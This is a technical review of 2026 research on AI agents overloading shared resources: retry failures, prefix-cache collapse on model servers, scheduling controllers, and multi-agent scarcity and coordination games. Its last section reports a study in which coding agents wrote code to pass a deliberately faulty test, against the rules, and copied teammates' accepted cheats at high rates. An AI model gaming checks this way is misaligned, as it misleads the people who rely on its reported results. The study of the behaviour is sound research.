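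On 15 April 2026, Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues ran 11 copies of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, through one account key and one network proxy (*HIVEMIND*, 2026). Three of the agents failed after connection errors, wasting about 135,000 tokens in total. Agyemang and colleagues believe that all 11 would have finished if they had started five seconds apart. That is plausible, but they report no rerun with staggered starts and no evidence that retries caused the errors.

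They then built a scheduler, HiveMind, that controls all the agents' access to the model, and tested it mainly on a simulated provider. In a scenario modelled on the incident, all 11 agents survived with the full scheduler. Seven died when the researchers switched off its retries, and nine died when they kept only its limit on simultaneous requests. Retries made a large difference in this test, but the numbers are small, and the full scheduler lost 18% of the agents in another test of the same scenario.

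Retries can therefore keep agents running as well as overload a server. HiveMind waited for increasing, partly random intervals before retrying and applied the same limit to retries as to other requests, so the retries could not all reach the provider at once. Agyemang and colleagues argue that agents retrying separately would trigger the rate limit again. Their tests don't show whether this is true, because the simulated agents without the scheduler apparently never retried.

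## AI agents that slow each other down through a shared cache

AI agents can overload a server they share even if none of them repeats a call. *When Cache Pressure Becomes a Trap* (Lu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a metastable failure that begins when the agents' conversations no longer fit in the server's memory. The extra load comes from the server redoing earlier work.

### Why agents resend their conversations

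A language model has no memory between calls. Anthropic's *How Claude Code uses prompt caching* explains that the company's coding agent therefore resends the whole conversation at every step, including its instructions and all earlier messages and tool results. New text goes at the end, so most of each call repeats the previous one.

Lu and colleagues replayed 216 sessions from Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that agents carry out by typing computer commands. The median prompt was 25,600 tokens long, and about 98% of all prompt tokens had already appeared in the preceding call. Prompts in everyday use can be much longer. In *TraceLab*, Zhu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) collected logs from 43 developers who used Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. The median step reused about 119,000 tokens of earlier text and added 875 new ones.

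Before a model can reply, the server has to process every token of the prompt. Engineers call this phase prefill, and the writing of the reply decode. Prefill produces intermediate values for each token, which the model uses as it writes. The server can keep these values in a prefix cache. If the next call begins with the same text, the server reads the stored values and processes only the new tokens, which can reduce prefill work by a factor of up to 50.

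Coding agents depend heavily on this saving. *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* (2026) describes a company whose agents read 99.3% of their prompt tokens from the cache when using Anthropic's Opus models. Providers charge about a tenth as much for cached tokens as for new ones.

### What happens when the cache is too small

The cache occupies scarce GPU memory, and a session needs its share even while its agent is running a tool, because the agent will soon send the same conversation again. The combined length of all active conversations is the working set. When the cache is full, the server discards whatever has gone unused for longest. If the discarded data belongs to an active session, its next call misses the cache, and the server has to process the whole conversation again.

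This extra work delays other calls. A session ends only after its last call, so slower calls make every session last longer, while new sessions keep starting at the usual rate. If 3 sessions start every minute and each lasts 10 minutes, about 30 are active at any time. If each lasts 20 minutes, about 60 are active, and their conversations need roughly twice as much space in the cache. The cache then evicts more conversations, which slows calls further.

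In Lu and colleagues' hardware runs, the share of prompt tokens found in the cache (the hit rate) fell gradually from 0.95 to 0.80 as the working set grew. It then dropped to about 0.3 when the working set reached roughly twice the cache's capacity. They call this drop the cache cliff.

In 1968 Peter Denning described a similar problem, in which a computer "thrashes" because its running programs need more memory than it has. He recommended suspending some programs until the rest fit. *CONCUR* (2026) reported thrashing in batches of AI agents, and *KAIROS* (2026) argued that even a short overload could leave a server persistently inefficient. Testing that claim requires removing the overload and seeing whether the server recovers.

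### Two surges on real hardware

Lu and colleagues ran an open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, on two GPUs, one for prefill and one for decode, using the serving program SGLang. The cache could hold 1.09 million tokens. New sessions started at random times, 3.3 a minute on average, and the researchers added more from minute 15 to minute 25.

After a surge of 33%, the server recovered within twenty minutes. After a surge of 100%, it stayed degraded for the remaining hour, although arrivals had returned to 3.3 a minute:

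| | Healthy service | After the 100% surge |
|---|---|---|
| Cache hit rate | 0.95 | 0.27 |
| Median wait for the first token of a reply | About 0.2 seconds | About 60 seconds |
| Prompt tokens processed per second | 2,500 | 28,000–35,000 |
| Goodput for sessions arriving in the next hour | 138 an hour | 17 an hour |

Goodput counts a session only if it finishes within four times the time it would take on an idle server and the model writes its replies fast enough. After the surge, the server still completed 80% as many calls as it did in the run without the surge. Much of the 88% fall in goodput therefore came from sessions that had become too slow to count.

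SGLang made the delays worse because it reserves decode memory for a call before prefill begins. As a result, calls still waiting for prefill held two-thirds of that memory. The decode GPU's memory was 97% full, but the GPU was writing only half as many replies at once as in the run without a surge.

Valse and Jannesari (2026), in *Inside the Trap*, infer that these hardware results come from single runs. Their own experiments and those of Huang and Liu (2026), in *Bursts That Outlast Themselves*, repeated the comparison many times. In each pair of runs, the same ordinary sessions arrived at the same times, and only one run had a burst:

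| Study | Serving program | Stayed degraded with a burst | Degraded without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and Liu | vLLM | 11 of 12 | 2 of 12 |
| Huang and Liu | SGLang | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Valse and Jannesari | SGLang and vLLM | 30 of 30 | 0 of 30 |

Valse and Jannesari used a very large burst of 200 sessions within a minute. In further tests at one load, bursts of 40 sessions did no lasting harm, bursts of 50 trapped the server in one run of three, and bursts of 60 trapped it every time.

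Huang and Liu also switched off the cache, which greatly reduced the server's capacity, and ran the server at about 80% of that lower capacity. After a burst of the same size, the backlog either shrank over the last half hour or had already returned to its old level, so the server didn't get stuck. The trap therefore depends on the cache, which also lets the server carry the higher load.

Events other than a surge of new sessions can also trap a server. Valse and Jannesari made every tool call 30 seconds longer for half an hour, which kept sessions active longer, and the server became trapped in all three runs. Huang and Liu emptied the cache and interrupted running calls, as a restart would, and one of five servers never recovered.

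All these experiments used recorded or artificial sessions, and Huang and Liu note that they have no evidence from servers in production. The simulated agents never gave up or retried. Real agents might give up, which would reduce the load, or retry, which would increase it.

### Ending the leftover sessions

To find out what kept the server slow, Lu and colleagues tried a different burst. For ten minutes, they added short sessions at four times the base rate. A healthy server finishes such sessions within five minutes. When the burst ended, about 110 sessions were active, 65 of them from the burst.

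In one run, the researchers ended all the burst sessions at that moment, and service returned to normal within two minutes. In the other, they let the sessions finish, which took up to 25 more minutes. By minute 50, the server had 1.7 times as many ordinary sessions active as in a run without a burst. The hit rate recovered briefly when the last burst session finished, then fell again. By minute 90, the server had 2.4 times as many.

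The hardware and the ordinary arrivals were the same in both runs, so the quick recovery is good evidence that sessions left over from the burst were keeping the server slow. The second run shows that the failure soon stopped depending on them. Ordinary sessions piled up while the burst sessions lingered, and were enough on their own to keep the cache from recovering. Ending the burst sessions at minute 50 would therefore have achieved little, because hardly any were left by then.

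### Arrivals and completions

Lu and colleagues describe the server with one main variable, the number of active sessions N. If new sessions arrive at rate λ and the server completes them at rate D(N), then

dN/dt = λ − D(N).

D(N) rises with N at first, because a lightly loaded server completes more sessions when more are active. It peaks when the cache can no longer hold all the conversations, then falls to a low level where the server recomputes most of what it reads.

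An invented curve shows the consequences. Suppose each session lasts 10 minutes on a healthy server, so that D = N/10 per minute up to N = 50. Between 50 and 80 active sessions, completions fall steadily from 5 to 2 per minute, and above 80 they stay at 2. With 3 arrivals per minute, N changes as follows:

| Active sessions | Completions per minute | Change in N per minute |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 | +1 |
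| 30 | 3 | 0 |
| 50 | 5 | −2 |
| 70 | 3 | 0 |
| 80 | 2 | +1 |
| 100 | 2 | +1 |

Arrivals and completions balance at N = 30 and N = 70, but only the balance at 30 is stable. Just above 30, the server completes more sessions than arrive, so N falls back. Just above 70, it completes fewer than arrive, so N keeps growing. The two points resemble the two points where a fixed demand crosses the nose curve.

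A higher base load brings the stable and unstable points closer together. At 4 arrivals per minute, the stable point is 40 sessions and the unstable one is 60, so 20 extra sessions are enough to push the server past the unstable point, compared with 40 at the lower load. At 4.5, the points are 45 and 55. At 5 they meet, and above that rate the server is overloaded.

Lu and colleagues found the same pattern in a detailed simulation. With one prefill GPU and three decode GPUs, a 300% surge trapped the server at half the load that would have overloaded it permanently. Near the overload point, a 50% surge was enough. They also scaled arrivals at Alibaba's cloud service down to the traffic of one such server and found that the busiest ten minutes exceeded the hourly average by 16 to 49%. A server running near its limit could therefore become trapped without any unusual event. This may have happened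 in the two runs of Huang and Liu's experiment that degraded without a burst.

### Why returning to the old load is not enough

In the invented example, if a surge raises arrivals from 3 to 4 per minute, N approaches 40 and stays well below 70, however long the surge lasts. If arrivals instead double to 6 per minute, N passes 70 after about 22 minutes.

Suppose arrivals stay doubled, at 6 per minute, until 100 sessions are active. When the surge ends, arrivals return to 3 per minute, but the server now completes only 2 per minute. It can recover only if arrivals fall below 2 per minute, even though it easily handled 3 before the surge. If operators cut arrivals to 1 per minute, N falls below 70 after about 27 minutes, and arrivals can return to 3 per minute. If they cut arrivals only to 1.8 per minute, N takes almost two hours to fall that far.

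Huang and Liu measured the required cut in traffic on hardware. They drove a server into collapse at 2.4 arrivals per minute and then reduced the rate. The remaining work stayed roughly constant at 0.6 arrivals per minute and grew at 0.84, so operators would have had to turn away at least two-thirds of the server's original traffic. Even at 0.36 per minute, the work shrank so slowly that the cache had not recovered when the test ended.

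The cache's contents are a further obstacle that a single curve for D(N) leaves out. After a collapse, the cache holds the wrong conversations, and the server has to process the right ones again before it can reuse them. Its hit rate therefore depends on its past states as well as current demand, which is called hysteresis. In Lu and colleagues' simulation, servers that had collapsed had hit rates of 0.26 to 0.37 when the working set was 1.6 to 1.7 times the cache's capacity, while those that had not collapsed reached 0.81 to 0.93 under similar demand.

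Valse and Jannesari show that an operator can misjudge how far to cut arrivals by measuring the trapped server's rate of completed sessions and setting arrivals just below it. As a backlog grows, recent sessions make up a large share of it. Their conversations are still short and need little processing, so the server completes sessions faster than it can sustain. When arrivals drop, the remaining sessions are older and longer, and completions slow down.

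They tested this on hardware, measuring rates as multiples of what the server could sustain with its cache switched off. The trapped server completed sessions at 1.32 to 1.41 times that rate. When they cut arrivals to 1.15 times that rate, all three servers were still trapped 105 minutes later. When they cut arrivals to 0.85 times that rate, the backlog shrank, but all three were still trapped after 105 minutes. The bias depends on the kind of session. It reversed when nearly every session had exactly 20 calls, and the trapped server completed fewer sessions than it could have sustained. A model that counts only active sessions can't represent either effect, because it doesn't include how far along each session is.

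### Pausing sessions instead of refusing them

Operators can avoid such drastic cuts by making some sessions wait between calls. In the invented example, if the server has 100 active sessions and a controller lets only 50 of them proceed, the server completes 5 sessions per minute. With 3 new sessions still arriving each minute, the queue of 50 clears in 25 minutes without the server rejecting any sessions.

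Huang and Liu compared several controllers on servers that had already collapsed:

| Control | Servers recovered | Time to recover |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 of 8 | |
| Limit new sessions only | 2 of 8 | 21–23 minutes |
| Adjust the limit according to delays, and pause sessions | 5 of 7 | 14–25 minutes |
| Cap the number of active sessions, and pause the rest | 7 of 7 | 6 minutes or less |
| Cap the total length of active conversations, and pause the rest | 7 of 7 | Under 5 minutes |

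Limiting new sessions works poorly because the sessions already admitted keep pushing one another's data out of the cache. The right cap on the number of sessions also depends on how long they are. On a larger model with more varied sessions, a session-count cap set under lighter load failed in all three runs, while the cap on total length succeeded in all three.

Valse and Jannesari rescued all nine trapped servers by capping the number of sessions, without refusing any. Paused sessions waited six to ten minutes on average. After the queue cleared, the researchers removed the cap, and every server stayed healthy under the same load until the test ended 43 to 79 minutes later. This is strong evidence that the servers had two lasting states at the same load, because the researchers could move them in either direction without changing the rate of ordinary arrivals.

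### Warning signs

Ordinary measures of utilisation gave little warning. Before the surge in Lu and colleagues' experiment, the server was using only a twelfth of its prefill capacity, and its queues and memory use suggested plenty of room. But that spare capacity depended on a high cache hit rate. When the hit rate falls from 0.95 to 0.27, the share of prompt tokens the server has to process rises almost fifteenfold, from 5% to 73%.

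Huang and Liu point out that the collapse can be mistaken for ordinary overload, because the GPU is busy and delays are long. They recommend monitoring the hit rate and comparing the number of active sessions with what the cache can hold. Willison (2026) quotes a member of the Claude Code team who says the team already has alerts on the hit rate and treats a low rate as an incident, because of its effect on cost and usage limits. An alert meant to warn of collapse would need a high threshold, because the hit rate falls so little beforehand.

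Lu and colleagues also tried to predict which servers are vulnerable. The danger arises if the cache becomes too small before decode memory fills up. If C is the cache's capacity, M the decode memory's capacity and f the share of active sessions that are using the server at a given moment, the cache is the first limit when roughly

C < M / (2f).

The server in their first experiment had a cache of 1.09 million tokens and decode memory for 1.66 million. By this rule, it was vulnerable if fewer than about 76% of active sessions were using it at once, with the rest running tools. A second decode GPU would double the decode memory and make the server vulnerable whatever that share was. Adding hardware in one place can therefore expose a server to this failure.

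They then compared a fuller version of the model, which also accounts for processing speeds, with 36 simulated servers:

| First limit in the simulation | Flagged as vulnerable | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Cache (17 servers) | 17 | 0 |
| Decode (19 servers) | 8 | 11 |

The model flagged every vulnerable server, but 8 of its 25 warnings were false. An operator could use it to rule out the problem, but would need to test any server it flagged. Finding every vulnerable server is also less impressive because the model used the simulator's own figures for the processing required. The comparison shows that a simple calculation can reproduce a more detailed one, but it doesn't show that the calculation can predict how real hardware behaves.

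### The BASIN controller

Lu and colleagues designed a controller called BASIN, which combines four measures:

- **Admission limits.** BASIN predicts the greatest length each conversation will reach. It makes new sessions wait when the total for admitted sessions would exceed a budget, which it adjusts according to the hit rate. Admitted sessions run to the end.
- **Fixed priority.** Each session's place in the queue depends on its arrival time plus one second for every 30 tokens of predicted length. A session expected to reach 60,000 tokens therefore ranks about 33 minutes behind a very short one that arrives at the same moment. Because the ranking never changes, later arrivals can overtake a long session only for a limited time.
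- **Borrowed memory.** Decode GPUs store conversations in their idle memory and give the space back when replies need it.
- **Shedding.** If arrivals exceed the server's best completion rate over a long period and the first session in the queue has waited 15 minutes, BASIN begins to refuse the sessions with the lowest priority.

The version that ran on real hardware was simpler. It served sessions in order of arrival and used their current lengths instead of predictions. On four H200 GPUs, with 20-minute surges of five times the normal load, it achieved 1.20 to 1.70 times the goodput of Continuum, the best competing scheduler, and 2.35 to 3.59 times that of HiCache, which only extends the cache into slower memory. HiCache stayed trapped in all four scenarios.

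On two H100 GPUs, the advantage almost disappeared, with 56.7 sessions an hour against 55.3 for Continuum. Protecting the cache helped little there because decode, rather than the cache, was the first limit.

The researchers tested the full controller only in simulation. It achieved 1.20 to 2.05 times the goodput of the best alternative in six scenarios. In another simulation, they switched it on after the server was trapped. The server then completed 99.9% of sessions, compared with 36% with HiCache alone, but needed 103 to 128 minutes to clear most of the backlog. Perfect predictions of conversation length raised goodput by another 10 to 51% in the simulated surges, but did not raise it under sustained overload.

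On sessions from SWE-bench Pro, a set of programming tasks, the simulator's goodput was within 5 to 11% of the hardware result for the simpler version of BASIN and three other systems. But it overestimated goodput by about a third for two other systems and by a factor of 2.6 for another. The hardware results support the general approach, but the extra benefit of predicting lengths and favouring short sessions still needs to be tested on a real server.

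## Experiments with groups of AI agents: scarcity, synchrony and copying

In the server experiments, recorded sessions and fixed timers produced the load, so the AI models' judgement did not affect it. Other researchers have let agents decide how much of a shared resource to request. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "competitive resource overreach" for individually reasonable requests that add up to more than the resource can serve.

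The term covers two different situations. If 60 people turn up for a bus with 50 seats, ten have to wait for the next one, which has just as many seats. In a voltage collapse, however, excess demand reduces the supply.

### Seven small models and a fixed capacity

Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, had seven agents compete for a resource that could serve C of them at a time, with C ranging from 1 to 6. Each agent ran a small, old language model from the GPT-2, Pythia or OPT families. Each round, every agent either requested access or held back. If at most C agents requested access, they each scored +1 and the others −1. If more than C did, the scores swapped.

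The models did not reason about this game. Each received a string of digits, showing how many agents had requested access in recent rounds, and predicted the next digit. Outside code, which knew C, turned the prediction into a probability q that the next round would have room. The agent then requested access with probability

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q),

where p is the agent's disposition. An agent with p = 1 follows its model's forecast, and one with p = 0 does the opposite. In the versions with learning, p changed over time.

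Groups that combined different models with learning overloaded the resource more often than the simplest population when capacity was below about half the number of agents, and less often when it was above that level. Johnson found the same crossover with 11 and 15 agents. In one version, agents could sense and join others with similar dispositions. They usually split into two opposed blocs of three, with one agent left over. A bloc of three fits within a capacity of four but overloads a capacity of two. With 15 agents, this grouping lowered overload by 11.9 percentage points when capacity was 40% of the population and raised it by 8.9 points when capacity was 67%.

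The simplest population is an uneven baseline because its request rate is set using the capacity, C, which the learning agents never saw. Johnson describes it as a group of identical models, but its overload rate is calculated for agents that each request access with probability C/7, so their average demand equals the capacity. The learning agents had to arrive at a suitable rate through their forecasts and scores. With C = 1, the calculated baseline overloads in 26% of rounds, while the most sophisticated group overloaded in 91.5%. Some of that gap comes from setting the baseline's request rate with C, not from any harm caused by learning or diversity.

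The comparison is also uneven when capacity is plentiful. With C = 6, the baseline agents make six requests on average and exceed capacity whenever all seven make a request, which happens in 34% of rounds. The groups that formed blocs still averaged three or four requests when more places were available. They rarely exceeded a capacity of six partly because they left a third to a half of it unused.

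Johnson advises a city with seven electric cars and two charging stations to give the cars identical, cheap software. That would work only if the software were already set to request a charge two times in seven.

Some agents scored very well while the group failed. With C = 1, agents that followed their model's forecast won 84% of rounds in the version with blocs. But no agent that requests access in an overloaded round scores, so most of these wins came from holding back and getting nothing. Capacity stayed the same from round to round, however many agents requested access.

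### Larger models in the same game

A month earlier, Mori and Johnson had played the game with groups of three or four commercial models in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026). These agents knew the number of players and the number of places. They saw the attendance in the last five to ten rounds and their own results, but could not communicate. Many had a personality written into their instructions, such as optimist or trend-follower.

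With four agents and two places, groups of larger models (GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5) overloaded the system in 72.5% of rounds. Groups of smaller models from the same companies did so in 53.8%. Agents that decided by tossing a coin would overload it in 31.25%. Mori and Johnson conclude that more capable agents can make a shared system less safe.

The coin toss is again a demanding standard, because the instructions told each agent to maximise its own score. An agent that requests access wins if at most one of the other three does. An agent that holds back wins only if all three others ask. If everyone requests with probability p, neither choice is better than the other when

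(1 − p)²(1 + 2p) = p³,

which gives p ≈ 0.65. At that rate the group overloads in 57% of rounds. The smaller models therefore did about as well as self-interested players could be expected to, and only the larger ones did worse. Mori and Johnson's appendix makes a related point for three agents and one place. The request rate that produces the most winners there leads to overload in 50% of rounds, against 26% for the rate that matches demand to capacity.

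The effect of model size is also uncertain. The 43 runs differed in personalities, group size and how the researchers added randomness, and Mori and Johnson acknowledge that these differences may explain part of the result. Personality had a large effect. In runs of the larger models with three agents and one place, groups of cautious agents overloaded in 25% of rounds and groups of optimists in 89%.

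Mori and Johnson's explanation is that capable models reason alike and so act together. Their data on the three optimists fit a simpler explanation, which is that each agent requested access far too often. The optimists' choices were almost uncorrelated, and three agents that independently request access 80% of the time would overload a single place in 90% of rounds.

### A recovered server and an idle one

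In Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari's *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), agents wasted capacity by crowding onto one server while another stood idle. Sixteen agents each had one job to finish within four rounds, on either of two simulated servers. Server A could process six jobs a round when it worked, and server B could always process two. A was down for the first two rounds. The status report ran two rounds late, so it still listed A as unavailable after A had recovered. The agents could not see one another's current choices.

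Few agents tried A unless the researchers had explained that it could recover. In one version, a 69-word explanation cut the share of deadlines GPT-6 Luna missed from 61% to 7%.

The researchers then tested what happens once the discovery is public. They scripted the earlier rounds so that nine jobs remained with one round to go, and showed every agent a record of a successful request to A. If m agents choose A and b choose B, the number of jobs completed is

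min(m, 6) + min(b, 2).

Seven requests to A and two to B would complete eight jobs. No model came close:

| Model | Where the requests went | Average jobs completed | With a private random number |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | Nearly all to A | 6.04 | Little change |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | All to A | 6.00 | Little change |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | All to A | 6.00 | 7.38 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | All valid requests to A | 6.00 | 5.71 |
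| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68% to B | 4.88 | 7.42 |

Agents with identical instructions and no contact can't agree on who goes where. If each independently chose A with the best probability, 0.74, they would complete 7.40 jobs on average. The last column shows results when each agent's instructions also included an unexplained random number. Two models used the number to spread out. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer in a third of these cases, and these refusals counted as waiting.

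A further test showed that the number helped because it differed between agents in a group. When all nine agents in a group received the same number, GPT-6.1 Sol completed 5.12 jobs, fewer than without a number. When the researchers distributed the same set of numbers so that each agent in a group had a different one, it completed 7.25. The overall share of requests to A was almost identical in both cases, so it doesn't explain the gain. The data centres in Virginia lacked such differences when they all counted voltage dips by the same rule.

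Unlike a load in a voltage collapse, an agent here could have improved its own chances by choosing the less crowded option. If eight others choose A, the ninth has a two-in-three chance of success at A but is certain to succeed at B. The agents did not know that only nine jobs remained, but telling GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5 this number did not remove the crowding.

The servers rejected excess requests without queueing them or slowing down. In tests with the same two models, the waste disappeared when only six jobs remained or the agents had one more round. Crowding therefore reduced the work completed only because of the deadline. The study covers two servers and one kind of recovery, and the same model's choices varied between test dates. For example, Claude Haiku 5.5 sent 26% of its requests to A in one test and 45% in another, before seeing the success record in either.

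### A reserve that agents can drain

Overuse did reduce the later supply in *Draining the Energy Commons* by Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026). Four copies of the same model each managed a household with solar power and a battery, and shared an energy reserve. The models tested were GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite and Grok-4.3. Each agent saw its own supply and demand and the state of the reserve, but not what the others had taken. It was told to keep its own electricity service going. It was also warned that heavy drawing could reduce future capacity, but was not asked to protect the reserve.

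The reserve replenishes itself like a fish population, fastest when it is half full. If it holds S out of a capacity K, it gains rS(1 − S/K) each round. K was 60 kWh at first, the reserve started at 30 kWh, and the four households together needed 11 kWh a round from it. The researchers varied only r:

| Reserve (kWh) | Gain per round, abundant setting (kWh) | Gain per round, scarcest setting (kWh) |
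|---|---|---|
| 45 | 10.3 | 6.9 |
| 30 | 13.8 | 9.2 |
| 20 | 12.2 | 8.1 |
| 10 | 7.6 | 5.1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

This closely resembles the nose curve. In the abundant setting, a steady draw of 11 kWh balances the gain at two reserve levels, about 43 and 17 kWh. The higher level is stable. Below the lower one, the reserve gains less than the households take, so it keeps shrinking. In the scarcest setting, the gain never reaches 11 kWh, so no balance exists unless the households take less. Heavy use also slowly reduced the capacity K.

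All three models kept the reserve healthy when the peak gain was at least as large as the demand. In the scarcest setting, 29 of 30 runs effectively emptied it within the 24 rounds, on average between rounds 14 and 20 depending on the model. The households then had to buy energy from the utility, over 90% of it in the second half of the run. They bought only 17 to 40 kWh in total, compared with a need of 264 kWh over the whole run, but an empty reserve no longer replenishes itself, so they would probably have had to buy more in a longer run.

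The agents could have avoided this by switching off some flexible demand. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated that a single planner with the same options would have kept the reserve at its most productive level. Self-interested households would have done the same if they valued each round at least 94% as much as the one before. At 90%, they would have drained the reserve about as much as the models did. The models may have been impatient, but poor planning or a misunderstanding of how the reserve renews itself would produce the same result. More reasoning cut Gemini's average shortfall from 46% to 10% of the most productive level, but did not help the other two models.

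This experiment reproduces the falling supply of a voltage collapse but not the escalating demand. An agent could request only what its own battery did not cover, and the utility met any shortfall at once, so unmet demand did not carry over into the next round the way it does when a client retries a call or a load keeps raising its conductance. The damage also came later, because the reserve delivered everything the agents asked for until it was nearly empty, whereas an overdrawn line immediately delivers less.

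### Hundreds of agents and one stock

*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied groups of up to 256 agents. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini each wrote hundreds of strategies as computer programs, half with instructions to favour the group and half with instructions to be selfish. The programs, rather than the models themselves, then played three games. Each program received the number of others that had cooperated, but not their identities.

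Only one of the games has a supply that overuse destroys. In each round, n agents harvest a stock S. A restrained agent takes S/2n and a greedy one takes S/n. The remainder, R, then grows by 2R(1 − R/k), up to the full stock k. These rules imply the following long-run results:

| Share of greedy agents | Stock before each harvest | Total harvest per round |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% of k | 50% of k |
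| 10% | 86% | 48% |
| 20% | 63% | 38% |
| 30% | 20% | 13% |
| One third or more | 0 | 0 |

In every round, a greedy agent takes twice as much as a restrained one, but the total harvest falls as more agents become greedy. The same conflict between individual gain and collective loss arises among loads on an overdrawn line.

Willis and colleagues also simulated 512 users who chose a model and an attitude and tended to copy users with higher scores. When the agents played the harvesting game in groups of four, the total ended up 91% of the way from the worst possible to the best. In groups of 64 it reached only 15%, and 81% of the users had chosen the selfish attitude. Groups of 64 are very unlikely to consist entirely of restrained agents, but small groups sometimes do, and their agents then do well enough for other users to copy them.

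Selfish users were not the only problem. Groups of 64 Gemini strategies that were all meant to favour the group still managed only 50%.

The decline in large groups depends on an assumed rule of imitation that leaves out product loyalty and limits enforced by providers. Each strategy could change during a game only as its own code allowed, and had only two actions to choose from. Willis and colleagues treat the results as signs of risk, not forecasts. They do mention a real case of overuse, in which AI companies' crawlers knocked some small code-hosting sites offline while competing to download training data.

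### Agents that act in step

Similar choices can overload a resource even if average demand is well within its capacity. Mori and Johnson give the general formula. If N agents each request access with probability p, and ρ is the correlation between any two agents' choices, the variance of total demand is

Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)ρ].

With 100 agents, p = 0.5 and no correlation, demand averages 50 with a standard deviation of 5, so it rarely exceeds 60. A correlation of only 0.1 raises the standard deviation to 16.5, and demand above 60 becomes common.

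Shared information can create such a correlation. In a version of the two-server test without an outage, Ezaki and colleagues showed agents how many requests each server had received in the previous round. In all 12 groups, all 16 agents first chose server A. The ten whose requests failed all switched to B, and the eight still waiting after that all went back to A. When the researchers hid the counts, most of the rejected agents tried A again, and the group finished sooner.

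Agents can also block one another completely. *DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) tested agents on a classic computer science puzzle in which philosophers sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours. Each needs both adjacent forks to eat, so if they all pick up their left fork at once, nobody can eat. Each agent saw only its own two forks and its own meals. With five agents acting simultaneously, the share of runs that ended in deadlock ranged from 25% for GPT-5.2 to 90% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared with 13% for agents that acted at random.

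Changing the procedure helped more than choosing a better model. Gemini's deadlocks disappeared when agents exchanged three rounds of messages before acting, or when half of them were told to reach for the right fork first. A single round made almost no difference. Most models avoided deadlock when agents acted in turn, though Claude Opus 4.5 still failed in 60% of runs, largely because its agents kept waiting. Each result comes from only 20 or 30 runs, and GPT-5.2's rate is not clearly different from the random agents'.

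A deadlock reduces what the group gets, possibly to nothing, because the agents hold one fork while they wait for another, not because anyone tries to take more. The model server that reserved memory for replies before it had processed the prompts lost capacity in a similar way.

### How wording aligned 17 agents

In *How a shared state is described determines whether AI agents synchronize* (2026), Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari placed 17 agents on a circle. At each of 100 steps, an agent read a description of the others' positions relative to its own and chose to move forward, stay or move back. It had no goal, no memory and no instruction to join the others. Each agent also drifted slowly at its own speed, so the agents would gradually spread out if they did not respond to one another's positions.

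To measure alignment, picture an arrow from the centre of the circle to each agent. The measure r₁ is the length of the average arrow. For N agents at angles θⱼ, it is

r₁ = |(1/N) Σ exp(iθⱼ)|.

r₁ is 1 if all the agents are at the same point and 0 if they are evenly spread, because the arrows then cancel. Two agents a quarter of a circle apart give 0.71. Two equal groups on opposite sides also give 0, although they are clearly ordered. The researchers therefore calculated a second measure, r₂, with all the angles doubled. Doubling puts opposite groups at the same point, so r₂ is 1.

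The researchers described the same positions in three ways. One was a summary of six numbers. The other two were histograms that listed the share of agents in each of 24 sections of the circle, labelled either by the section's centre or by its boundaries. The table shows how many of six runs ended with r₁ at 0.9 or more, for two sizes of step:

| Description | GPT-5.4 mini, small steps | GPT-5.4 mini, large steps | Claude Haiku 4.5, small steps | Claude Haiku 4.5, large steps |
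|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six-number summary | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Histogram, centres | 0 | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| Histogram, boundaries | 0 | 0 | 5 | 6 |

With the summary, every GPT group aligned and no Claude group did, while with the histograms, no GPT group aligned and most Claude groups did. Within each model, the starting positions and the rules of motion were the same for all three descriptions. When the researchers set the step size to zero, so that choices had no effect, the groups moved identically. The descriptions must therefore have caused the difference by changing the agents' choices.

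The summary leaves out some detail that the histograms keep, so part of the effect may come from missing information rather than wording. But the models also responded differently to the two histograms, which contain the same information. In a separate test with fixed positions, adding irrelevant text around the same six numbers changed GPT's choices considerably. Ezaki and colleagues did not test whether irrelevant text alone would align a group or break it up.

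These agents shared no resource, and alignment neither helped nor harmed them. The result still matters for shared resources because a designer can't assume that agents will spread out or crowd together just because they did so with another model or status display. The result comes from only six starting arrangements, one set of instructions and two models.

### Cheating that spreads by example

Agents can also pass a habit to one another. Vaid's *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026) reports 17 experiments on reward hacking, which is passing an automated check by exploiting its flaws instead of doing the task properly. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, so correct code always failed. The rules forbade writing code just to satisfy that test and required agents to report any task they could not complete. In the team experiments,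 an agent could open a record of the code its teammates had submitted, usually with a label showing whether the system had accepted it.

Most of the 20,111 agents ran GPT-5.6 Luna. Working alone, 7% of them cheated. In teams, 94% of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat went on to cheat, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. A single example was often enough:

| Model | No accepted cheat in the record | One | Three |
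|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Luna's high starting figure probably comes from a sentence in the team instructions saying that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. In a separate experiment with agents working individually, that sentence alone led 30 of 68 to cheat. Claude Opus 5.5, by contrast, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see a cheat that had been accepted.

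Vaid suggests that agents may copy an accepted cheat because it looks like permission and because it shows a method that works. Both reasons seem to matter. When a note said that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%, so permission made a difference. But in another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, and 59 of the agents that then saw the cheats still cheated.

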